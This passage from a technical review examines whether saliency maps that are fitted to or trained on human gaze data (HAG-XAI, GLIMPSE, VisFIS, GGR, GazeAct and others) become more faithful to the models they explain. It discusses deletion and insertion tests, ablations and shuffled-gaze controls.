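ResNet-50's maps seem closest to human attention, but each kind of network needed its own explanation method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the method. For ResNet-50 on X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to ScoreCAM more than doubled the correlation with human attention. ScoreCAM weights each activation map by the network's confidence when the image is masked with that map. The low correlations on X-rays may also partly reflect noise in the gaze of a single radiologist.

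On X-rays, Vision Mamba's correlation with human attention was about zero, but its Jensen-Shannon similarity was the highest, at 0.82. This measure compares two distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. A nearly flat map can produce the same pattern, so these scores are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the map highlights the right places and is wrong only about how strongly. Suppose a radiologist's gaze over four regions is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model's map is 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26. The Jensen-Shannon similarity is 0.96 and the correlation is exactly zero, yet nobody could use the model's map to find where the radiologist looked. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate single network on the X-rays, at 64%.

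The influence of the explanation method is easier to see when the network is held fixed. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) explains the written answers of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. It multiplies the model's attention weights by their positive gradients, gives more weight to deeper layers, and combines the maps for all the words in an answer. Shen compared the resulting maps with those from the picture-sharpening experiment that HINT used for training.

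GLIMPSE reached a rank correlation of 0.250 and an NSS of 1.014, computed over the brightest 5% of each human map. The next-best method reached 0.171 and 0.591. Across all six methods, the rank correlation for the same model ranged from −0.153 to 0.250. An earlier study with a different model and method found −0.20 and concluded that such models attend to very different things than people do. Shen argues that the explanation method caused that result. That may be true, but greater similarity to human attention can't show which method is right, because using it as the test assumes that the model attends to what people attend to.

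Shen similarly argues that human alignment does not guarantee faithfulness and that a mismatch does not make the model's evidence invalid. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, the model correctly answered clay. People had looked mainly at the player, whereas GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. In another picture, people looked at the body of a rowing boat, whereas GLIMPSE highlighted the oars and the splash, which are better evidence of the direction of travel. Adjusting these two maps to match human attention would have raised their alignment scores but moved the highlights away from useful evidence.

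A similarity score is most informative when gaze played no part in fitting the map and the score clearly beats both a centre prior and an outline of the object. Such a score is good evidence that the map picks out details of the individual image that people also look at, but it doesn't show whether the network used those details. In Shen's deletion and insertion tests, the human attention maps did slightly better than GLIMPSE, although they contain no information about the model. With the top 30% of patches removed, the deletion score was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.617 for GLIMPSE (lower is better). With the same share restored, the insertion scores were 0.502 and 0.424 (higher is better). So on average the model depended heavily on the places people had chosen, even though the model and people diverged in cases like the tennis court.

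## Whether the adjusted maps still describe the model

Liu and colleagues found that human attention maps scored higher than saliency maps on tests of faithfulness for object detectors, as they had for Shen's vision-language model. This gave them a reason to expect that gaze data could make a detector's saliency maps more faithful as well as more plausible. For image classifiers, they found that saliency maps scored higher than human attention maps.

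### The scores

Liu and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests in 100 steps. They filled deleted areas with random colours and started insertion from a black background. For detectors, they capped the changed area at the combined area of all the boxes the detector drew. If the boxes cover a tenth of a street scene, each step changes 0.1% of the picture and the test stops once 10% has changed.

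Because their deletion score is the drop in confidence, a larger score means a more faithful map on both tests. In many other papers, a smaller deletion score is better.

For the two classifiers, human attention maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps. Maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task, but still less faithful than the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps. Liu and colleagues therefore expected that fitting to gaze would raise only plausibility. HAG-XAI was slightly less faithful than the unadjusted methods in most comparisons, except for insertion on Xception, where it scored highest.

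For detectors, human attention maps beat the existing methods on insertion in most cases, and on deletion for Yolo-v5s, although the viewers knew nothing about how the detectors worked. HAG-XAI then raised three of the four scores on image set A, compared with FullGrad-CAM++:

| Detector and test | FullGrad-CAM++ | HAG-XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s, deletion | 0.448 | 0.566 |
| Yolo-v5s, insertion | 0.010 | 0.084 |
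| Faster R-CNN, deletion | 0.776 | 0.670 |
| Faster R-CNN, insertion | 0.056 | 0.129 |

The insertion scores are low for every method, probably because a few patches of street on a black background give a detector little information. In the 2024 journal version, Liu and colleagues again conclude that HAG-XAI improves faithfulness for detectors and reduces it for classifiers.

Two further results favour HAG-XAI. In their conference paper, Liu and colleagues report that its maps for Yolo-v5s were more faithful than the human attention maps they had been fitted to. A map that only imitated gaze would have no obvious reason to do better than gaze, so the adjusted maps probably keep some useful information from the detector. Liu and colleagues also computed the unadjusted maps at many layers of both detectors, and none reached HAG-XAI's insertion score, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain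 the gain.

### Why classifiers and detectors might differ

Liu and colleagues think that people and detectors use similar features to find vehicles, and that existing explanation methods capture those features poorly. They argue that people and networks use different features in classification, so adjusting the map to match gaze data makes it less representative of what the network uses.

Hsiao (2026), in *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research*, gives a reason for the difference in classification. People take in a picture one fixation at a time, so they look at the most diagnostic features first, whereas a ResNet-50 processes all the relevant features in parallel. A gaze map of a lion may therefore cover the face but miss the mane and paws, which also raised the network's score. In a vehicle search, by contrast, viewers have to look at every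 vehicle, so their pooled gaze covers most of the objects the detector reports.

The contrast could also come from the quality of the maps that HAG-XAI starts with. For ResNet-50 and Xception, the weighted sum in Grad-CAM already gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score, before the method drops the negative values. That sum has no error for gaze data to correct, so adjusting it can easily make it worse. Some improvement is still possible, because each cell responds to a large area of the image and the tests remove individual pixels. The detectors' raw maps are patchy or covered in a grid pattern, and many kinds of smoothing might improve them. If this explanation is right, the same contrast would appear even if people and detectors relied on quite different features.

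One way to test the similar-features account is to look at individual images. If human-like maps are faithful because people and detectors use the same features, a FullGrad map should score better on the images where it looks more like gaze. Liu and colleagues calculated these correlations:

| Detector | Similarity to gaze and insertion | Similarity to gaze and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s | 0.18 | −0.03 |
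| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The deletion correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The insertion correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between images, and 0.09 for less than 1%.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. The reported p-values imply a little over 600 data points from only 320 images, presumably because each image counts once for FullGrad-CAM and once for FullGrad-CAM++. If each image counted once, a correlation of 0.09 would not be significant. For Faster R-CNN, FullGrad-CAM++ also did better than FullGrad-CAM on both similarity and insertion, so pooling the two methods would by itself produce a positive correlation. But single-image scores are noisy, and most insertion scores for the FullGrad methods are close to zero, which leaves little variation for similarity to predict. The weak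 correlations therefore give the account little support, but they do not refute it.

The method most similar to human gaze also had the highest insertion score for one detector but not the other. For Faster R-CNN, FullGrad-CAM++ scored highest of the four unadjusted methods on both measures. For Yolo-v5s, FullGrad-CAM++ had the highest similarity (0.355) and an insertion score of 0.010, while Grad-CAM++ had the lowest similarity (0.245) but the highest insertion score (0.022).

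HAG-XAI's maps for Yolo-v5s matched gaze equally well whether or not a vehicle was partly hidden. Yet the insertion score was 0.099 for images with partly hidden vehicles and 0.037 for the others. Scenes with partly hidden vehicles probably contain more traffic, and the test can restore more of the picture when there are more detected boxes. If so, the insertion score partly measures how crowded a scene is.

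Related studies do find similarities between Yolo-v5s and people. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* (2023) found that the features the model attended to were closer to those of people who focused on a few places than to those of people who explored widely. The focused people also performed better. *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data* (2024) found that the network's neck, which combines features before the final output, resembled human attention during detection, while the earlier backbone resembled attention during passive viewing.

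These findings make the similar-features account more credible, but they also rest on comparing the network's maps with gaze. Hsiao, a co-author of HAG-XAI, warns that researchers must confirm that a model's maps are faithful before comparing them with human data. The argument for HAG-XAI starts from the claim that existing maps for detectors are unfaithful, so similarity between those maps and gaze is weak evidence for the similar-features account.

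### How the tests can favour smooth maps

A human attention map is bright over a wide area, while a FullGrad map for Yolo-v5s is bright in only a few cells and zero nearly everywhere else. Suppose the detected boxes cover 10,000 pixels and the FullGrad map is above zero in 2,000. After 20 of the 100 steps, all the remaining pixels have a value of zero. The other 80 steps then depend on how the software breaks ties, and they may restore sky or empty road. A blurred map still orders pixels sensibly at that stage because its brightness fades gradually around each vehicle.

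A result in the conference paper fits this explanation. When Liu and colleagues deleted only a small area, FullGrad-CAM was more faithful than human attention maps, but it became less faithful than them as the deleted area grew. They take its advantage at small areas as a sign that the method finds some specific key features. If so, the unadjusted map correctly showed the most important places, and its lower overall score came from the many pixels it left unranked. An engineer looking for the cause of a mistake might prefer the unadjusted map.

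The cap on the changed area adds to the advantage of broad maps. A map that shaded every detected box evenly would delete all the objects by the last step, even though it would not show which parts of a vehicle mattered. Human attention maps and HAG-XAI maps tend to fill the vehicles, so they are closer to this evenly shaded map than a map with a few bright cells is.

For Faster R-CNN, the unadjusted maps did better on deletion than both HAG-XAI and the human attention maps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the maps' fragmented grid pattern, which scatters the deleted pixels across the vehicle and may disrupt detection even if those pixels are unimportant. They consider the deletion score unreliable for this detector and disregard it when comparing its layers.

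This is a reasonable objection, but it applies to the insertion test too. If an image of a car is divided into 64 squares like a chessboard, deleting the 32 black squares leaves no two neighbouring squares intact, while deleting 32 squares in one block leaves half a car. The chessboard pattern will probably lower confidence more. If the same squares are inserted onto a black canvas, the block shows half a recognisable car and the chessboard pattern shows only fragments, so the chessboard pattern will probably raise confidence less. Fragmentation therefore raises a map's deletion score and lowers its insertion score. If the unadjusted deletion score of 0.776 is too high for this reason, the unadjusted insertion score of 0.056 is probably too low, and some of HAG-XAI's gain on insertion comes from removing the grid.

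The improvement for Yolo-v5s is better evidence because both scores rose, and fragmentation alone would not raise both. But when Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that smoothing accounted for most of the improvement.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared explanation methods without any human data. The model was a vision transformer that classified 116 breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant with 57% accuracy. The methods included HiResCAM, which uses the same cell-by-cell product as FullGrad-CAM, and Grad-CAM, which produced more diffuse maps. Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on both tests. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, HiResCAM 0.583 and a random order of patches 0.505.

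HiResCAM achieved 59% of Grad-CAM's gain over a random order. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of the steps, the scores were 0.126 for the random order, 0.165 for HiResCAM and 0.172 for Grad-CAM, so HiResCAM achieved 85% of the gain. The same restriction raised its share in the deletion test from 54% to 71%. HiResCAM, the sharper method, fell behind Grad-CAM mostly in the later steps, as the unadjusted maps for Yolo-v5s seem to have done.

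However, diffuse maps do not automatically score well. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three diagnoses, so the resulting maps no longer explained a single diagnosis. Grad-CAM's averaged maps were still diffuse, but they did worse than HiResCAM's on both tests. Being diffuse seems to help a map that already highlights roughly the right places.

### From street scenes to books and bottles

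The everyday pictures from MS-COCO show how well the parameters fitted on street scenes transfer. Liu and colleagues give the same overall figures in their conference paper on Yolo-v5s, so these results are for that detector. Higher is better throughout:

| Objects explained | Deletion: FullGrad-CAM | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: HAG-XAI | Insertion: FullGrad-CAM | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: HAG-XAI |
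|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.521 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.133 |
| Person | 0.382 | 0.651 | 0.683 | 0.006 | 0.101 | 0.146 |
| Car | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| Chair | 0.647 | 0.724 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| Book | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.908 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Bottle | 0.703 | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.004 | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| One random object per image | 0.407 | 0.647 | 0.679 | 0.005 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

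HAG-XAI did best in every row, so its parameters are useful beyond the images they were fitted to. But these few blur widths and weights contain no information about how people recognise a book or a bottle. Their success on other images is therefore better evidence that HAG-XAI corrects a general fault in the raw maps than that people and detectors rely on similar features.

The size of HAG-XAI's gain depends heavily on which method it is compared with. Its overall scores are 2% higher than Grad-CAM's on deletion and 22% higher on insertion. FullGrad-CAM, which HAG-XAI builds on, scores far below both methods. Most of HAG-XAI's improvement over FullGrad-CAM therefore makes up for the drop in scores caused by removing Grad-CAM's gradient averaging.

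The loss in the last row is surprising because FullGrad-CAM is meant to explain individual objects. Yet when Liu and colleagues explained one random object per image, Grad-CAM did much better on both tests. FullGrad-CAM located the object better, but its map was not more faithful by these measures. Other explanation methods for detectors show a similar trade-off, and some point to the right object almost every time but do worse on faithfulness tests.

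Researchers usually measure localisation by comparing a map with a box or outline that people drew around the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) cautions that this comparison penalises a faithful map whenever the model also uses the surroundings. The paper therefore reports localisation and faithfulness scores side by side. Similarity to gaze has the same weakness, since viewers searching for cars look mostly at cars.

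### Unnatural images

A street scene full of randomly coloured patches, or pieces of a car on a black canvas, is unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the model's response to such images may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests this by optimising maps for the insertion test and then examining what happens inside the network. A high insertion score doesn't guarantee that the network processes the partial image internally as it does the full one, and even blank black images can produce high confidence. This matters for HAG-XAI because its insertion test uses a black background.

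Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. The table shows the confidence that remains after deletion, so lower is better. Attention masking, which is possible only in transformers, leaves a patch out of the network's calculation instead of covering it.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
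| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Both methods did about as well as a random order with black patches, but clearly beat it with attention masking. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network wherever they appeared. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the replacement changes which method ranks first, but this is weaker evidence because the two leading methods were always within each other's margin of error.

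Not every study finds such sensitivity. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) replaced black pixels with blur, noise and several other alternatives in its own deletion-based measures, and the trends stayed the same. HAG-XAI's scores therefore need to be checked for this sensitivity on each detector, for instance by repeating the insertion test on a blurred background.

Faithfulness tests also rank explanation methods differently, as the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows by comparing deletion and insertion with two other tests, ROAR and ROAD. ROAR removes the most salient pixels and retrains the network before measuring its accuracy, while ROAD replaces pixels so that the image stays closer to natural ones. The review also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation that can outperform leading methods on existing measures.

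A deletion test follows only the score of the predicted class, so even a perfect one would miss a possible drawback of HAG-XAI, which is that its maps may not separate that class from a similar one. Elisha and colleagues propose following the difference between two classes instead. To test an explanation of why a detector classified a pickup as a car and not a truck, for example, researchers would remove the brightest areas and record the probability of "car" minus the probability of "truck". If the map shows what decided between the two, the difference should shrink quickly. Removing an area that supports both classes equally would barely change the difference, although it could improve an ordinary deletion score. This measure would suit HAG-XAI because treating negative gradients as positive tends to make the maps for different classes more alike.

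### Maps trained for faithfulness

Researchers can also optimise maps directly for faithfulness, without human data. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network to produce maps for a trained model. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the map ranks highest and masks the rest. The second network is rewarded when the model's output for the masked image stays close to its output for the full image. Because k varies, training improves the whole insertion curve.

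They prove that the best ranking for the curve also gives the best set of pixels of every size, as long as each best set contains all the smaller ones. Real images can break this condition. For example, the horns might be the best single clue to a cow while the best pair is the head outline and the legs, so no single ranking can give the best set of both sizes. Their method also passed a test of whether the maps change when researchers randomise the model's weights. A human attention map would fail this test because it doesn't depend on the model.

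Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, aim to satisfy ten faithfulness measures at once, partly because these measures often conflict. For images, they start with the maps of 14 existing explanation methods, remove near-duplicates and discard any map that does poorly on one of the ten measures. They train a separate network, the explainer, to imitate the rest. Later in training they gradually switch to a second objective, which tests many sets of image patches and favors maps where removing a set with more total saliency causes a larger change in the model's output.

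Guo and colleagues tested the explainer on 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tables. It had the best average rank over the ten measures in all 12, with two ties. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its average rank was 3.3, compared with 4.5 for the best rival and 7.0 for Grad-CAM. An average of 3.3 means other methods still ranked above it on some measures.

Both parts of the training were necessary. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the full method scored 0.127 on deletion (lower is better here) and 0.568 on insertion. Training only to imitate existing maps gave 0.185 and 0.501, and training only on the second objective gave 0.380 and 0.552.

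Guo and colleagues used the ten measures both to select the training maps and to judge the explainer, so a good score partly confirms that the training worked. HAG-XAI's high similarity to gaze has the same weakness. But the training of Guo and colleagues' explainer depends on how the model responds, so the explainer can learn to highlight features that people would never look at. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such features may also belong in a faithful explanation, but HAG-XAI cannot learn to highlight them from gaze data.

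HAG-XAI has its own advantage over DeepFaith when a model changes, because it calculates each map from the current detector's activations and gradients. Its maps can change as soon as the detector does, even if the fitted blur no longer suits the new version. DeepFaith's explainer, once trained, uses only the image. If engineers retrained a detector to stop it relying on shadows, an explainer trained on the old version would keep highlighting shadows until they retrained the explainer too.

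## Whether the human data are what produces the gain

HAG-XAI's maps match gaze better than the maps it starts from, and some models trained on gaze answer more questions correctly. Neither result proves that the human data caused the improvement. Fitting a map to gaze also smooths it, and an extra training objective changes a model even if the objective is meaningless. To isolate the effect of the human data, researchers can leave them out, replace them with random numbers, or use a shuffled control, which pairs each image with the human attention map of another image. They need to test alignment (the match with human attention), accuracy and faithfulness separately, because human data can improve one of these without the others.

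### The blur in HAG-XAI

Liu and colleagues tested HAG-XAI's three components alone and in combination on both detectors. The components are the two blurs, the functions that rescale positive and negative values, and the normalisation that gives every object the same total brightness. With none of them, the method is FullGrad-CAM++. Higher is better in every column:

| Components | Yolo-v5s: correlation | Deletion | Insertion | Faster R-CNN: correlation | Deletion | Insertion |
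|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.535 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Rescaling | 0.295 | 0.391 | 0.002 | 0.540 | 0.761 | 0.054 |
| Normalisation | 0.314 | 0.392 | 0.002 | 0.546 | 0.768 | 0.057 |
| Blur | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.081 | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Blur and normalisation | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.082 | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.131 |
| All three | 0.691 | 0.566 | 0.084 | 0.720 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

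For Yolo-v5s, the blur alone accounts for at least 93% of the improvement on each measure. For Faster R-CNN, it accounts for 57% of the gain in correlation, and adding the normalisation accounts for nearly all the rest. The blur alone also gives Faster R-CNN its best insertion score, while its deletion score falls.

The rescaling functions, which turn negative gradients positive, contribute almost nothing. Adding them to the other two components raises the correlation by 0.004 for Yolo-v5s and 0.002 for Faster R-CNN, and slightly lowers both of Faster R-CNN's faithfulness scores. Leaving them out would therefore barely lower the correlation, and the maps would no longer show evidence against an object as evidence for it.

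Rescaling and normalising the Yolo-v5s maps without blurring them gave very poor results, with a correlation of −0.315 with gaze and an insertion score of zero. Yet their deletion score was 0.533, well above the 0.448 of the unadjusted maps. If maps this poor can improve on deletion, HAG-XAI's higher deletion score for Yolo-v5s is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

Blurring a map raises its correlation with gaze partly because the human attention map is itself blurred. Suppose each map contains one round Gaussian spot in a large, otherwise dark image. If the spots have standard deviations s and h, and their centres are a distance d apart, the correlation is approximately:

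r ≈ 2sh / (s² + h²) · exp(−d² / (2(s² + h²)))

The first factor equals 1 when the spots have the same width. The second falls as the spots move apart, but more slowly when they are wide. The human maps for the driving scenes have a blur of 30 pixels, which gives these correlations:

| Width of the spot in the saliency map | Same place | 30 pixels apart | 60 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
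| 30 pixels | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 60 pixels | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Widening a correctly placed spot from 5 to 30 pixels triples the correlation, although its location doesn't change. A 30-pixel spot that is 30 pixels off target scores far better than a sharp spot exactly on target. When the error is 60 pixels, a blur twice as wide as the human one scores best, so fitting the blur can also hide that a map marks the wrong place.

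The ablation doesn't remove the human data completely, because the blur-only version still learned its widths from gaze. Liu and colleagues didn't test a blur chosen without human data. They could have used the starting widths, fitted the widths to the insertion test, or used Zhao and Chan's rule, which sets the blur from the size of the detected object. If such a blur reached a correlation of about 0.67 and an insertion score of about 0.08 for Yolo-v5s, eye tracking would have added almost nothing. Fitting HAG-XAI to shuffled gaze would show how much of the gain depends on where people looked in each image.

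### A filter that uses no gaze

Saliency maps can become more similar to human gaze without human data in the formula. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) starts from attention rollout, which estimates how much a vision transformer draws on each patch of an image. Each layer of the paper's transformer has 12 attention heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, then multiplies the results across layers.

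Their method, RFEM, multiplies each head across the layers separately. It then sets values at least K standard deviations above that head's mean to 1 and all others to 0. The final map is the sum of the filtered heads, with more weight for heads that had a higher maximum.

They tested it on photographs of Mexican buildings (MexCulture), 284 of which have gaze data from people identifying the architectural style, and on 1,000 SALICON images. Deletion here measures the confidence that remains, so lower is better:

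| Images and method | Correlation with human maps | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MexCulture, rollout | 0.410 | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| MexCulture, RFEM | 0.450 | 0.867 | 0.323 |
| SALICON, rollout | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.324 |
| SALICON, RFEM | 0.603 | 0.518 | 0.323 |

The filter improved the correlation on both datasets, but the faithfulness scores hardly changed on SALICON. The gains are much smaller than HAG-XAI's, though the models and images are too different for a direct comparison. Gaze may also have influenced K, because Ayyar and colleagues compared six values of it on MexCulture using similarity to gaze among other measures.

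RFEM removes weak values from diffuse, noisy maps, and HAG-XAI uses a blur that spreads out strong values. In both cases, correcting a technical fault made the maps look more like human attention maps.

### Random regions in place of human ones

In explanation-guided training, the human data could matter more, because they can influence millions of weights. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this for two related methods, HINT and SCR. HINT trains a question-answering network to rank image regions as people do. SCR penalises the network when a correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one.

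They trained the same network with human importance scores, inverted human scores, fixed random scores, and random scores that they redrew on every pass through the data. The first two columns of results are for VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and test. The others are for the ordinary version of the dataset. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs:

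| Importance scores | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, ordinary | SCR, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, training the network to rely on the wrong image regions worked as well as training it to rely on the right ones. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant, and the versions got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time or more.

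Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, so the network had learned the usual answers less thoroughly. This helps when the usual answers change between training and testing, and hurts when they stay the same. To check the explanation, they replaced the importance scores with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

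The human scores did improve alignment. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions. It was for 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR, and the versions with inverted or random scores did worse. HINT also lost less accuracy on the ordinary dataset with human scores than with inverted or random ones.

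Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded with a method that makes fuller use of the marked regions. Besides aligning the network's gradients with them, it trains the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it has only unimportant ones, and to give unimportant regions no weight. The baseline in the third column uses no human data. It trains on images with random regions hidden, which controls for the benefit of practising on incomplete images. The figures are accuracies in percent on test questions whose usual answers differ from those in training:

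| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random regions hidden | VisFIS | VisFIS with random importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

The content of the supervision clearly matters here, but only VQA-HAT has human attention maps, the same collection that HINT used. CLEVR-XAI has exact outlines of the relevant objects, and GQA lists the relevant objects for each question. The gain over the better of the two baselines is 4.7 points with exact outlines and 1.9 with human attention maps.

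For VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues also left out the yes/no and counting questions. HINT had gained most of its accuracy on yes/no questions, and in this test it scored 27.4%, below ordinary training. Leaving out those questions probably makes it harder for a model to gain accuracy just by giving the usual answers less often.

The most accurate version of VisFIS did not produce the most human-looking maps. On CLEVR-XAI, training on alignment alone raised the rank correlation between the network's maps and the marked regions from 0.29 to 0.37. The full method lowered it to 0.23 but was more accurate, at 43.8% against 41.6%. The marked regions evidently helped in ways that the similarity score doesn't measure.

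Poor data may also have hidden some of the benefit of such training. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the network's input included all the relevant objects for only 30% of their GQA training questions. For the other questions, the object detector had missed or mislabelled at least one relevant object, so training often directed the network to regions that did not contain the answer.

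When Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training and tested on questions with complete input, VisFIS's gain on questions with changed answers rose from 0.9 to 6.3 points. The same corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz draw no firm conclusion from this because that dataset's object labels are sparse and its questions often require common sense. The best evidence that marked regions improve accuracy in question answering therefore comes from exact object labels, not from records of human attention.

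### Human attention from the wrong image

A control that shuffles the human attention maps among images is stricter than one that uses random numbers. The shuffled maps are as smooth as correctly matched ones and as bright in the middle, but they contain no information about the images they are paired with. A model can learn little from them except the average human attention map, which is a centre prior.

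*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* uses this control for a vision transformer trained on SALICON, whose maps record mouse movements as a substitute for gaze. The training loss gives equal weight to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's attention rollout map and the human map, and to a penalty for any change in the model's final summary of the image. The model trained on matching maps aligned better with human attention than the original model or the one trained on shuffled maps on all five similarity measures.

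The study also measured whether the models shared two human tendencies, giving more attention to small objects than to large ones and more to people and animals than to other things. The figures are differences in attention density, so a positive number means the human preference:

| | Small over large | Animate over inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.007 | 0.021 |
| Shuffled maps | −0.0004 | 0.025 |
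| Matching maps | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| People | 0.030 | 0.077 |

Shuffled maps produced about 40% of the change in the preference for small objects and half of the change in the preference for living things. Without this control, the entire change would have looked like an effect of the human data. The remaining change is good evidence that image-specific human attention changes a model's maps, though the model remained far from human levels.

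Statistical tests gave strong evidence that accuracy was no different from the original model's on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, and objects in unusual positions. This is partly because the loss penalises the model for changing the summary of the image that its last layer uses to compute the answer.

A similar procedure failed on ResNet-50, where the correlation with human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The paper attributes this to the lack of a separate attention mechanism in convolutional networks. But the correlation fell even though the training was supposed to raise it, so the training settings may also have been unsuitable.

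Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, tested shuffled gaze on a vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. A larger model then wrote examples of reasoning for the smaller model to learn from, with each step referring to a point in the image. In one version, the larger model had to write a step for every fixation. In another, called GGR, it could skip some fixations and add other points.

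They measured alignment in bits per fixation. A score of 0 means that the model's points predict human fixations no better than a guess spread evenly over the image, and each additional bit doubles the probability that the prediction gives to the fixated places. One half of the viewers predicted the other half with a score of 1.97. The last two columns show the results after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no gaze:

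| Training examples | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy, later | Alignment, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | | |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | | |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as suggestions (GGR) | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Shuffling removed the alignment and left accuracy almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that the alignment came from the human data. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because training on every fixation had barely improved accuracy, leaving little gain for shuffling to remove. Forcing the model to explain every fixation also left it about 8 points behind the model that learned from examples without gaze.

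Comparing GGR with training without gaze is more informative. Gaze added 1.1 points of accuracy before reinforcement learning and none after it. Gaze also explains only part of the improvement in alignment. Alignment rose from 0.46 to 0.99 without gaze data, which is about three quarters of the rise to 1.15 with GGR.

A robot experiment gives the clearest evidence that human gaze can improve performance. For Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, 20 people controlled robot arms through a screen while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers then trained a model to do the tasks itself, with an extra objective that pulled its attention towards a target map. On six tasks, such as placing a cup on a plate, the success rate depended strongly on the target:

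| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
| None | 59.5% |
| Middle of the image | 55.5% |
| Whole image equally | 49.5% |

Central and uniform targets did worse than no target, so extra training on attention doesn't help by itself. Predicted gaze provided more than half of the benefit without new recordings, though a network that predicts gaze also depends on earlier human data. Recorded gaze did 6.3 points better than predicted gaze, which is slightly more than the margin of error of about 5 points with 600 attempts per model. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. Another useful comparison would be to use outlines of the cup and the plate as targets, since people controlling a robot mostly look at the objects they are handling.

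Increasing the objective's weight tenfold reduced average success to 58.0%, below that of the model with no target. Pani and colleagues conclude that gaze works best as a gentle influence.

### Alignment and accuracy are not faithfulness

A successful shuffled control can't establish faithfulness, because an attention map can change without much effect on what the model uses. The loss in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* encourages such a change because it protects the model's final summary of the image. The paper argues that the reversed preference for small objects reflects a real change in how the model represents images. Deletion tests on the models trained with matching and shuffled maps would help settle this.

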